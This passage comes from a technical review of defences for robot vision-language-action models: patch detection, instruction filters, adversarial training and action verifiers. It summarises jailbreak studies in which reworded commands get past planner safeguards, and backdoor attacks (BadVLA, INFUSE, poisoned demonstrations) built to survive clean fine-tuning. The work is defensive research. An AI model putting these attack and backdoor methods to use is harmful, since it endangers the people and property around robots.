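$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\lVert a_t^k - \tilde a_t^k\rVert,$$

where $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the commanded changes in position for the original and altered image and $T$ is the length of a chunk. Hancock and colleagues set the threshold at 2 millimetres for objects and 1 for backgrounds, after a few trials on their own robot.

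Five distracting objects reduced the success rate of Octo, a small open VLA, by 40 points from its usual 67%. BYOVLA restored the usual rate, but removing every object on the list without checking whether it affected Octo did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images contained similar clutter, so an imperfectly repaired image resembled them less than the cluttered one did. Clutter reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 100% to about 60%. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points, and removing every listed object worked about as well. The vision-language model often overlooked some of the clutter. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 15 to 30 trials.

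BYOVLA is one of the few methods designed for the access a deployer has, but a closed model makes it harder to run and tune. With $K=5$ and five suspicious objects, it needs 30 action chunks before the robot moves. $\Delta$ is also above zero even for a region that has no influence, because two random samples differ anyway. A deployer who can't fix the seed should first compute $\Delta$ between repeated calls on the same unaltered image and set the threshold above that.

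Hancock and colleagues did not test adversarial patches. BYOVLA would probably remove one if the vision-language model listed it and blurring it changed the actions. But blur has given weak results as a defence, which suggests that a blurred patch can mislead the model just as the original did. The actions would then stay the same, and BYOVLA would leave the patch in the image. Replacing the region with plain grey would be a better test. In most cases, Hancock and colleagues ran the check only on the first image, so it would miss a patch that came into view later.

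### Defences that read the model's internals

RECLAIM, the defence that Zhu and colleagues compared with PAD, also edits the image before the VLA acts on it. But it needs the VLA's internal attention and action-token probabilities, as well as the joint readings and the camera's calibration. Every 20 control steps, it does the following.

1. Find regions that have drawn strong attention for some time.
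2. Compute from the joint readings where the arm and gripper appear in the image, and discount the attention there, since a working model should look at its own hand.
3. Take up to five remaining regions, try nine edits on them, such as grey filling, blurring and inpainting, and run the VLA on the edited images.
4. Keep an edit only if it reduces the attention on the region and a different kind of edit leaves the attention on the rest of the scene similar.
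5. Apply the edit with the best score, and reuse it in the following steps as long as it remains valid.

The score of an edit is

$$J = r + \lambda\,\frac{\Delta H}{s + |\Delta H|},$$

where $r$ is the relative drop in attention on the region, $\Delta H$ is the drop in the entropy of the action probabilities (a measure of how undecided the model is), $s$ reflects ordinary variation in entropy, and $\lambda$ limits how much the second term counts.

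RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success under UADA patches from 0% to 52.92%, 12 points more than PAD did. It did about as well against EDPA and UPA-RFAS, but reached only 38.33% against a fourth attack, UPA. On NORA, another open VLA, success rose only from 37.08% to 40.12%. With no patch in view, RECLAIM lowered success on the long tasks from 50% to 30%, though with only 20 attempts per condition. Zhu and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attacker.

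Choosing the right regions matters more than choosing how to fill them. When Zhu and colleagues painted all the suspicious regions grey, success fell to 7.08%. A deployer with only score access could compute the entropy term for a model that outputs action tokens, but could not see the attention that RECLAIM uses to find and check the regions.

The best results come from the visual-proprioceptive consistency check of Wang, Xu and Li, which builds on their finding that transferable patches distort the model's view of its own arm. The check uses the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to compute which image squares should contain the arm. It then measures how closely the vision encoder's features for each square resemble typical arm features, compared with typical background features. Turning these scores into weights $\pi_k$ that sum to 1 gives the discrepancy

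$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from square $k$ to the nearest square that should contain the arm. If the features look like an arm only where the arm should be, $D$ is close to zero. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence uses gradients to find the squares that contribute most to it, excluding the real arm, and masks them inside the encoder one after another until $D$ is back to normal.

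Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold using clean images with random noise patches, so it doesn't depend on any particular attack. The check then detected 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, and wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. For the picture of a second arm, which the image-only methods missed, it scored 0.97 on OpenVLA and 0.95 on π0.

Detection restored much of the success lost to attacks. Averaged over the four LIBERO task groups, OpenVLA's success rate under UADA rose from 0% to 64%, compared with 68% with no attack. π0's success rate under VLA-Hijack rose from 21% to 89%. Neither model's success rate fell on clean images. When OpenVLA controlled a real WidowX arm to put a toy duck in a bowl, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

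Unlike most of the other studies, this one includes adaptive attacks. Wang, Xu and Li optimised UADA patches to preserve the arm's features in one version and to keep $D$ low in the other. In both cases, the more the patch evaded the check, the less harm it did, until it was no worse than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of patch, on OpenVLA, in one task group. They acknowledge that a patch that hides the bowl and leaves the arm alone could get past the check.

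*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) works entirely inside the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into separate features, to find one feature that becomes active when a patch is in view. The method reduces that feature only when a small classifier on the hidden states detects the patch. With a patch that appeared ten times during each attempt, π0.5's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% with no attack. A deployer without access to hidden states can't reproduce this modest gain. The experiment also shows that π0.5 is vulnerable to patches built on π0.5 itself, even though it resisted those built on its ancestor.

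### Replacing the model's features with an arm detector

Part of the consistency check needs no access to the VLA. A deployer normally has the joint readings, the manufacturer's model of the arm and the camera's calibration. For a point $p$ on the surface of the gripper, they can compute its expected position in the image as

$$u = \Pi\big(K,\; T_{\text{camera}}\, T_{\text{arm}}(q)\, p\big),$$

where $T_{\text{arm}}(q)$ moves the point to where the joint readings $q$ place it, $T_{\text{camera}}$ converts the result to the camera's viewpoint, and $\Pi$ projects it onto the image using the lens parameters $K$. Doing this for many points gives an outline of where the arm should be.

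The other part reads the VLA's features, which a closed service doesn't provide. The deployer could instead train a separate detector on pictures of the arm and run it on every image. The software would raise an alarm if the detector found arm-like regions far from the outline or no arm inside it, with the threshold set from clean recordings. This adaptation is an inference, because Wang, Xu and Li tested only the version that reads the VLA's features.

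The converted check should still catch a picture of a second arm, a covered or frozen camera, and a camera knocked out of position. Wang, Xu and Li's version could often detect a rotation of 3 degrees (AUROC about 0.85) and did better with larger ones.

The converted check measures where a separate detector locates the arm, rather than where the VLA does. A patch optimised against the VLA's encoder may not affect that detector. The detector would then find the arm where the joint readings place it and raise no alarm, even though the VLA is acting on a distorted view. The detection rates above therefore don't carry over to the converted check.

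A public VLA might be a better substitute than an ordinary detector, though this too is untested. A patch built on OpenVLA should distort OpenVLA's view of the arm whether or not it affects the closed model. A deployer could run OpenVLA's encoder on their own computer and apply the original check to it. An alarm would then mean that someone has probably placed a patch in the room, even if the patch is harmless to the robot. The check could miss patches built on other public models or by querying the closed model directly.

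The deployer also has to respond to alarms differently, because they can't mask squares inside a closed encoder. They can paint over the region in the image, which carries the risks shown in the grey-filling experiment, or stop the robot. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and one image per second, a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop needlessly about once a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these stops, but only to a limited extent, because consecutive images look alike and probably cause the same mistakes.

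### Filters on instructions

Instruction filters mostly address harmful requests from users. An embodied-reasoning model can refuse such a request in words, but a VLA can only output actions, so any refusal has to come from the software around it.

RoboGuard, one of the better-known filters, checks a planner's output. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a language model first translates a list of safety rules into temporal logic for the current scene. Temporal logic can express statements about sequences of events, such as that the robot must never enter a room while someone is asleep there. An automaton, a simple program that follows the plan step by step, then checks whether the plan breaks any of these formulas. This check is exact, but the language model can make mistakes in the translation.

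Yeke, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, paired each of 590 images with one harmful and one harmless command, because a filter can block every attack by rejecting every command. In one scene, the harmful command is to smash a water bottle against the counter and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer. They measured the share $S$ of attacks that the system rejected and the share $U$ of harmless commands it accepted, and combined them as $2SU/(S+U)$, which is close to zero if either share is.

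Yeke and colleagues tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the predecessor of Google's current planner. With no attack, it rejected 88.39% of the harmful commands. They then reworded the commands using four published jailbreak methods and defended the planner with either RoboGuard or a safety prompt from Google researchers. The results below are averages that weight the six image collections equally.

| Defence | Attacks rejected | Harmless commands accepted |
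|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 93.7% |
| Google's safety prompt | 65.9% | 97.8% |
| RoboGuard | 65.1% | 100% |

About a third of the attacks still got through. One rewording method, conceptual deception, succeeded at least 93% of the time in four of the six collections whichever defence was active, and RoboGuard made no difference to it. Yeke and colleagues observed that RoboGuard sometimes drops words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it translates a command into a plan, which removes the reason for rejecting the command. RoboGuard did help against RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak method, reducing its success rate from 81.11% to 31.11% in the collection that Yeke and colleagues built.

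The benchmark is a weak measure of how a robot would behave, because the model only answers "okay" or "deny" to a single still image. The number of accepted commands rose when the defence was added. A filter that only rejects commands can't cause this, so adding the defence must also have changed how the model answered.

Filters that screen a VLA's instructions are less able to detect harm when the requested action is ordinary. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, took five LIBERO tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a harmful reason to each, such as making a dog sick. They wrote three versions of each reason, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly. π0.5 completed the task in 95% to 97% of attempts with every version, about as often as with a harmless reason. The table gives the share of instructions that three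 public text filters and a group of human readers flagged as harmful.

| | Harmless reason | Implied harm | Stated harm | Blunt harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Human readers | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

People recognised most of the implied harm, so the text contained enough information to detect it. Karne and Balaji suggest that the filters miss it because their developers built them for chat, where people usually say what they want. When thresholds were strict enough to catch implied harm in more than half of the attempts, most filters also flagged about 10% of harmless robot instructions.

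Internal access would not have solved this. A classifier on π0.5's hidden states flagged only 12% of the instructions with implied harm and 16% of the others. A user with bad intentions can also leave out the reason and say only "Put the cream cheese in the bowl", which no text filter can distinguish from the same instruction given by a well-meaning user.

These filters also don't address the small edits that made VLAs fail or go to the wrong object, since a misspelt word isn't a harmful request. None of these studies tested a simpler option for deployers whose robots perform a fixed set of jobs, which is to match each instruction to a list of approved sentences and send the model the stored wording. That would remove such edits, as long as nobody can alter the list or make the matching step choose the wrong job, but it would also give up much of the flexibility people buy these models for.

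### The cost in time

In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the same graphics card, OpenVLA took 265 milliseconds per control step without a defence and 2,420 milliseconds with an accelerated version of PAD. They estimate that the original version would need 10.6 seconds. A task of 300 steps would take about 80 seconds undefended and 12 minutes with the accelerated version. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes a local way to estimate mutual information that needs less computation and is intended to run in real time on small devices. This may reduce the delay.

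RECLAIM takes 548.9 milliseconds per step on average, but most steps take 263 milliseconds and every twentieth takes 5.9 seconds. A six-second pause may be acceptable when a robot moves a bowl, but unacceptable when it hands something to a person or works on a moving belt.

LIBERO success rates don't reflect the delay a defence adds, because the simulation pauses while the defence computes. In a real room, objects and people may have moved by the time the cleaned image reaches the model. Action chunks help, since the defence has to run only once per chunk, but a one-second chunk is still too short for PAD. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the delay by changing the model in training, which a deployer could attempt only through hosted fine-tuning. Certified masking adds delay because its proof requires many extra model calls.

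A defence's speed matters less for instructions than for camera images, because a text filter needs to run only once per instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that language-model checks such as RoboGuard's can run about once per second, which is too slow to check every motor command but fast enough to check a planner's next step.

In the table, the delays for PAD and RECLAIM are what each adds to OpenVLA's own computing time.

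| Defence | Access it needs | Result in tests | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG or blur | Image only | Failures under attack 81.0% to about 80%; strong JPEG largely blocked one other attack | Very small |
| PAD | Image only | OpenVLA success under UADA 0% to 40.83% | About 2.2 s per step |
| BYOVLA | Queries | Up to 40 points regained with ordinary clutter; untested on patches | About 2 s, plus up to 3 s once per task |
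| RECLAIM | Attention and action-token probabilities | OpenVLA success under UADA 0% to 52.92% | 0.28 s on average, 5.6 s every 20th step |
| Visual-proprioceptive consistency | Encoder features, gradients and attention | OpenVLA success under UADA 0% to 64%; real robot 5 of 20 to 16 of 20 | Not reported |
| Detect and Suppress | Hidden states, read and changed | π0.5 success 26.0% to 32.4% | Not reported |
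| Text filters | Instruction only | Flag 92% to 98% of blunt harm, 0% to 6% of implied harm | Once per instruction |
| RoboGuard | Planner's text, safety rules and a map of the scene | Attacks rejected 59.3% to 65.1% | About 1 s per check |

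## Experiments in hardening a model through its interface

Cleaning the inputs leaves the robot model itself as vulnerable as before. Adversarial training changes the model, by training it on inputs designed to make it fail. The standard form solves

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_w(x \oplus \delta),\, A\big)\Big],$$

where $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $x \oplus \delta$ is the camera image with patch $\delta$ pasted in, $A$ is the demonstrated motion and $L$ measures the error.

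The training alternates between an inner step, which searches for the patch that most damages the current model's performance, and an outer step, which adjusts the weights so that the model produces the right motion despite the patch. Both steps use gradients, so they require access to the weights. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider can run the outer step for a deployer, but the deployer has to get the patches elsewhere.

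### Adversarial training with weight access

Xu, Koh and colleagues, who introduced the EDPA patch in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also published a defence against it. They retrain only the vision encoder $E$ and compare its output with that of a frozen copy of the original, $E_0$:

$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(x\oplus\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

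They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the two terms count equally. The first keeps a clean image's features unchanged, so the rest of the model still works without retraining. The second pulls the patched image's features towards those of the clean one. The patch changes throughout training and restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, which keeps the encoder from overfitting to a single pattern.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that matching features is not enough. Their own patch, AGSD, draws the attention of the action tokens away from the gripper and the target object. Their defence, SARF, also retrains only the encoder, but it minimises

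$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{feat}} + L_{\text{att}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{geo}}.$$

Each term compares the model being trained, which receives the patched image, with a frozen original that receives the clean one. $L_{\text{feat}}$ compares their features. $L_{\text{att}}$ compares how the action tokens distribute attention over the image squares. $L_{\text{geo}}$ compares how similar the squares are to one another, and gives most weight to the squares the instruction refers to.

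The table gives OpenVLA's average success over the four LIBERO task groups.

| Patch in view | No defence | EDPA's defence | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| Random pattern | 50.5% | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| UADA | 2.7% | 21.7% | 73.2% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% | 72.6% |
| AGSD | 0% | 3.5% | 71.4% |

EDPA's defence almost cancels the effect of random patterns and recovers part of the success lost to UADA and EDPA patches, but it hardly helps against AGSD. SARF brings success close to the normal rate against every patch. In tests on a real PiPER arm, with 100 attempts at each of three tasks, a printed AGSD patch reduced average success from 72% to 23%. SARF raised it to 65%, while EDPA's defence raised it to 40.7%.

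Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the AGSD patches against the SARF-trained model, so the 71.4% comes from an adaptive attack. But they kept AGSD's original objective, which centres on pulling the model's attention, and SARF trains the model to resist that pull. A patch designed to exploit some other weakness might do better. Zhang and colleagues tested the defence only on OpenVLA, and write that applying it to a flow-matching model would first require finding the equivalent attention pathway.

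### Uploading patched demonstrations

A deployer with hosted fine-tuning could try the following substitute.

1. Build patches on public models, such as the likely ancestor or an open VLA from the same family.
2. Paste them into copies of the demonstration images and keep the recorded motions unchanged.
3. Upload the copies together with the clean originals, and let the provider train on both.

If a share $\rho$ of the images carries a patch from the fixed collection $P$, the provider's training then approximates

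$$\min_w\; (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_w(x),A)\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\in P}\big[L(f_w(x\oplus\delta),A)\big].$$

This keeps the outer step of adversarial training, in which the model learns to produce the right motion with a patch in view, but omits the inner step, which searches for patches that hurt the current model. After a few thousand updates, the model may handle every patch in $P$ and still fail on one that an attacker builds later.

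The deployer also can't use the terms that compare features or attention, because an upload contains only images, instructions and motions. In SARF, removing the attention term raised OpenVLA's failure rate under AGSD on the layout tasks from 17.0% to 87.5%, and removing the feature term raised its failure rate on clean images from 14.4% to 31.6%. A provider's ordinary training on motions works differently, so these figures don't predict how the hosted route would perform.

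The choice of public model probably matters a lot. A patch that doesn't disturb the closed model produces no errors for training to correct, and Pang and colleagues found that patches built on π0.5's ancestor hardly affected π0.5. A customer of Physical Intelligence would probably do better with patches built on the company's open π0.5. If even those have no effect on the hosted model, attackers who start from π0.5 would also struggle to disturb it.

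A deployer could use queries to restore a slow version of the inner step by running the black-box attack of Han and colleagues on the fine-tuned model, adding the new patches to the upload and fine-tuning again. At that attack's default budget of 204,800 queries per patch, a deployer may manage only two or three rounds, whereas EDPA's defence changes its patch thousands of times. The deployer should also warn the provider, because the traffic would look like a real attack.

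Pasting also has practical problems. A patch at a random position sometimes covers the object the robot needs, and Xu and colleagues warn that such images could harm the encoder. They also couldn't align one patch across the main and wrist cameras. Recording some new demonstrations with a printed patch on the table would fix the alignment but take more work. The motions must stay correct, since training on patched images with wrong motions would plant a backdoor.

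No published experiment appears to have tested patched demonstrations on a hosted service.

### Fine-tuning on disturbed camera images

The closest experiment used models to which the researchers had full access. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on camera hardware, such as shining a laser into the lens, corrupting the image signal with electromagnetic interference, or blurring the picture by disrupting the image stabiliser with ultrasound. The researchers simulated six such disturbances and fine-tuned four open VLAs on LIBERO data, 30% of which was disturbed, with the type and strength chosen at random. Creating the disturbed images required no gradients, so a deployer with only black-box access could prepare the same data to upload for fine-tuning.

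The table averages success over the four task groups, and in the last two columns also over the six disturbances at medium strength.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Disturbed, before | Disturbed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.7% | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.4% | 86.6% | 95.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

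OpenVLA gained the most from retraining, though unevenly. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 44.4% with blurred images, but only from 4.2% to 15.6% with images that were cut up and stitched together wrongly. The π models had little to gain in simulation. On a real Franka arm, laser blinding made all four models fail in all ten attempts, but Lu, Chen and colleagues tested the retrained models only in simulation.

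These results support uploading disturbed images when the deployer knows which disturbances to expect. The tests used the same six types as the training, none of which was an optimised patch, so the results give little information about unexpected disturbances.

### Robustness to lighting and the loss of colour

Robustness training can also remove abilities that the usual tests don't measure. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) presents FLARE, a spotlight attack. Using only the robot's behaviour, it searches for the light colour, brightness, height and beam angle that push the arm furthest off course. In three LIBERO task groups, the optimised light reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open VLA, from 58.4–89.4% to zero. Even random lights reduced it to 7.8–22.4%.

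Ordinary data augmentation seemed to protect SmolVLA against the optimised light. Watanabe and colleagues trained a second SmolVLA on images with randomly altered hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Under the optimised light, this model succeeded in 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of attempts in the three groups, close to its results in normal light.

They then gave both models greyscale images. The original model almost always failed, but the augmented one did about as well as in colour, scoring 90.5% in greyscale and 89.8% in colour in one group. It had learned to ignore colour, but this did not show up on LIBERO because its tasks rarely require distinguishing objects of the same shape by colour. On a real arm told to pick a red or a blue ball, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of attempts in normal light. The augmented model succeeded in 48.8%, and nine in ten of its failures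 involved the wrong ball.

The remedy, ChromaGuard, leaves the hue unchanged and varies the other four properties. With it, SmolVLA picked the right ball in 95.0% of attempts in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. π0.5's results in normal light changed much less. It picked the right ball in 47.5% of attempts without augmentation, 40.0% with ordinary augmentation and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. Each of these figures is uncertain by about 11 points, so the differences could be due to chance. π0.5 often confused the colours even without augmentation.

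ChromaGuard suits the hosted route well because its alterations are random and need no access to the model. Watanabe and colleagues state the full min-max problem but replace its inner step with random sampling, and the resulting model still withstands an optimised spotlight. This probably works because lighting has few dimensions, so random values of four image properties cover most of what a lamp can do to a picture. By contrast, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours has 7,500 numbers, and random patterns will almost never resemble an optimised one.

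A deployer can run the greyscale test with queries alone. Similar tests could remove other cues that the job depends on, such as the print on a label. Any hardened model also needs retesting on clean images for each kind of task, because an average can hide a larger loss on one kind. In *Phantom Menace*, π0's success rate on clean images fell by only about two points on average, but by nearly eight in the long tasks.

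### Sampling several actions and choosing one

Some methods improve the robot's behaviour without training the VLA. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, V-GPS, designed explicitly for models whose weights the user can't access.

1. Ask the VLA for $K$ actions, $a_1,\dots,a_K$, for the same image $s$ and instruction $l$.
2. Score each with a separate value function $Q(s,a,l)$, which estimates how well the task will go after that action.
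3. Carry out the action with the highest score, or draw one at random with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ favours high scores more strongly.

The value function was trained on about 175,000 public robot demonstrations. Each step of a demonstration gets a reward of −1, except the last three, which get 0, so an action scores higher the sooner it should lead to success. The training also penalises high scores for actions unlike those in the data, because a value function can greatly overestimate such actions.

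In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of calls to the VLA by sampling only a few actions from it. They fit a normal distribution to the movements and decide whether the gripper opens or closes by a vote among the samples. They then draw further candidates from that distribution, which takes almost no compute, and score them with a verifier based on the vision-language model LLaVA-7B. To train the verifier, they produced 20 million pairs of actions and labelled the action in each pair that was closer to the human demonstration as better.

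| Test | VLA | Alone | With V-GPS | With RoboMonkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks, real arm (Nakamoto and colleagues) | Octo-small-1.5 | 24% | 44% | – |
| Six simulated tasks (Nakamoto and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 24% | 27% | – |
| Four simulated tasks (Kwok and colleagues) | OpenVLA | about 38% | Worse than alone | 47.5% |
| Four unfamiliar tasks, real arm (Kwok and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 35% | 30% | 60% |
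| Long LIBERO tasks (Kwok and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 49.8% | – | 56.5% |

The two groups disagree about whether V-GPS helps OpenVLA. Their set-ups must have differed considerably, since OpenVLA alone averaged 5% on four simulated tasks in one study and about 38% on the same four in the other. Nakamoto and colleagues also tried several values of $K$ and $\beta$ in simulation and reported the best for each VLA, which biases the results in favor of V-GPS. The real-arm comparison in *RoboMonkey* had only 40 attempts per method.

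Sampling more actions can lower success, because the value function is more likely to overrate a bad one. When Nakamoto and colleagues trained the value function differently from their main version, the robot placed an aubergine in a basket in 59% of trials with 10 samples and 35% with 100, compared with 49% for the VLA alone. With the main version, success peaked at 84% with 50 samples.

Taking 50 samples on their own computer raised the time per step for Octo, a small VLA, from 75 to 120 milliseconds. A hosted model may need a separate call for each sample. A one-minute task with one action chunk per second would then take 3,000 calls instead of 60. It would take 240 calls with four samples per chunk, the number Kwok and colleagues used when they studied the sampling. Their system needs about 650 milliseconds to sample and check 16 candidates on one high-end graphics card. It also samples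 single actions, and extending it to whole chunks could make the motion jerky or average two good routes into one that hits the obstacle between them.

All of this requires the VLA to return different actions for the same input. A deployer should check this first, because a service that always returns the most probable action provides only one action to choose from.

The experiments with V-GPS and RoboMonkey measured ordinary success, with no attacker. If each sample is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least one of $K$ is good with probability

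$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For $K=5$, this is 83% when $p$ is 0.3 but only 5% when $p$ is 0.01. A strong patch can push $p$ close to zero, and the samples will tend to go wrong together because they all come from the same patched image. When Nakamoto and colleagues combined their value function with a policy that acted at random, the combination never succeeded. The verifier also receives the patched image, and an attacker could optimise one patch against both LLaVA-7B and an open VLA. An altered instruction would also mislead the verifier unless the deployer gives it the original wording.

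Newer verifiers mostly improve how candidates are scored. *VeriSpace* (2026) adds finer geometric comparison of the candidates. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a verifier for π0.5 that learns from the outcomes of earlier runs, which a deployer would have in its logs. *RL²-VLA* (2026) combines a verifier with steering of the model's output. It reports that π0's success rate on unfamiliar wordings is 10.1 points higher with this method than with one that rephrases the instruction. The tests in *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) include 420 altered LIBERO tasks. All these tests use ordinary disturbances, so they provide little evidence about how a verifier would perform against an opponent who can optimise against it.

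*Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that external verifiers fail in unseen conditions, but RoboMonkey's results on unfamiliar tasks conflict with this. Its alternative needs at least score access, because it compares the model's action-token probabilities with those the model produces when parts of the input are hidden.

### Steering the starting noise

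A flow-matching or diffusion model turns random noise into motion, so choosing the noise influences the motion. Wagenmaker and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called DSRL. If the denoising itself adds no further randomness, the action is a fixed function of the situation $s$ and the starting noise $w$,

$$a = \pi(s, w).$$

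DSRL trains a small second network to choose the noise $w$ for each situation. The robot attempts the task and records the situation, the noise, the reward and the next situation. Reinforcement learning then uses these records to train the small network to favour noise that led to success. *OGPO* (2026) describes a variant that draws several noise vectors and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. Both versions keep the large model frozen and only need to run it forwards.

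Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore suggest that DSRL could adapt proprietary models through an interface. The interface would have to accept the noise as an input, which ordinary query access doesn't allow. The workflow Physical Intelligence describes for its hosted models has no step for supplying it.

The size of the action space is another obstacle. For a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each, the second network has to output 350 numbers at once. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to the larger action spaces of VLAs. The usual workaround repeats the same noise for every action in the chunk, which departs from the noise the model was trained on. The paper proposes searching for one noise vector that works well in every situation, so there is no second network to train.

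That search can overstate how well the best-scoring vector works. Testing 50 vectors with 20 attempts each takes 1,000 attempts, and even if all 50 had a true success rate of 70%, the best would probably score about 90% by chance. The best-scoring vector needs to be tested on a new set of attempts before anyone relies on it.

I found no test of DSRL against an attack. DSRL rewards noise that worked in the situations the robot practised in, so there is no particular reason to expect it to help against a patch that was absent from practice. Practising with patches in view might help, provided some noise still leads to the right motion.

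If a provider accepted a random seed, the deployer might be able to run a crude version of the single-vector search by trying many seeds and keeping the best. The seed would have to determine the starting noise completely, and the result would hold only until the provider changed the model or its sampling code.

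## Experiments with poisoned models and unannounced model changes

All the defences described so far assume that the model behind the interface is sound and stays the same. A deployer of a closed model cannot inspect its training or the server that runs it. An attacker may have planted a backdoor before the deployer's first query, a fault or an intruder may have altered the weights in the server's memory, or the provider may have switched to a newer model without notice.

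### How a backdoor gets into a VLA

Most published attacks poison the training data by adding demonstrations in which the robot does the wrong thing while a trigger, such as a particular mug, is in view. *AttackVLA* (2025) classed every VLA backdoor known at the time as data poisoning. One of them, TabVLA, makes the robot open its gripper whenever the trigger appears. An attacker who runs the training can also hand over a modified checkpoint.

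*BadVLA* (2025) considers a customer who pays another company to train a VLA. The attacker at that company first retrains the vision encoder $E$ while comparing it with a frozen copy of the original, $E_0$:

$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2 - \alpha\,\lVert E(x\oplus\delta)-E(x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term keeps the features of a clean image $x$ unchanged. The second pushes the features away from the clean ones when the trigger $\delta$ is in view, almost the reverse of EDPA's defence, which pulls them together. The attacker then freezes the encoder and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. The action head never learns to map the displaced features to actions, so when the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course and fails. No demonstration contains a wrong motion, so watching the recordings would not expose the attack.

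The poisoned OpenVLA models succeeded in 93% to 100% of LIBERO attempts without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The triggers tested were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. JPEG compression and added noise hardly weakened the attack.

### Whether fine-tuning removes it

A deployer with hosted fine-tuning could try to overwrite a backdoor in the base model by training on their own clean demonstrations. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed the INFUSE attack to survive this. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision encoder and language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head. They then trained the backdoor into the stable parts only, using an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. Finally, they fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data, as a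 customer would.

| Model, after clean fine-tuning | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.0% | 3.1% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 90.7% | 8.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 28.3% | 5.3% |

The real-arm result is the weakest of these, because even the unpoisoned model succeeded in only 29.3% of attempts. The location of the backdoor made a large difference. INFUSE scored 95.3% on OpenVLA, using a measure of roughly what share of normal success the trigger destroys. The score was 42.2% when the researchers poisoned the whole model and 10.8% when they poisoned only the parts that change most. *ATAAT* (2026) similarly attributes its own backdoor's survival to confining it to parameters that later training barely updates.

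The two studies disagree about how well BadVLA survives fine-tuning. In its own paper, the attack still scored between 71% and 100% after fine-tuning on a different group of LIBERO tasks. When Zhou and colleagues tested it, its average score fell to 31.7% on OpenVLA and 45.2% on π0.5. Clean fine-tuning may therefore weaken a backdoor, but a deployer can't rely on it. BadVLA sits in the vision encoder, so the outcome may depend on how much of the encoder the later fine-tuning changes, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't control.

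### Poisoned demonstrations in the deployer's own upload

The deployer can also introduce the backdoor, for example by buying poisoned demonstrations from a contractor. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on four real-world tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The poisoned demonstrations were meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when an extra blue cup was on the table, and put the cup on a white plate instead. With the cup present, the robot did this in 46 of 80 attempts and failed at the task it had been given in 72. Without the cup, it succeeded at its task in 48 of 80 attempts, about as often as an unpoisoned model.

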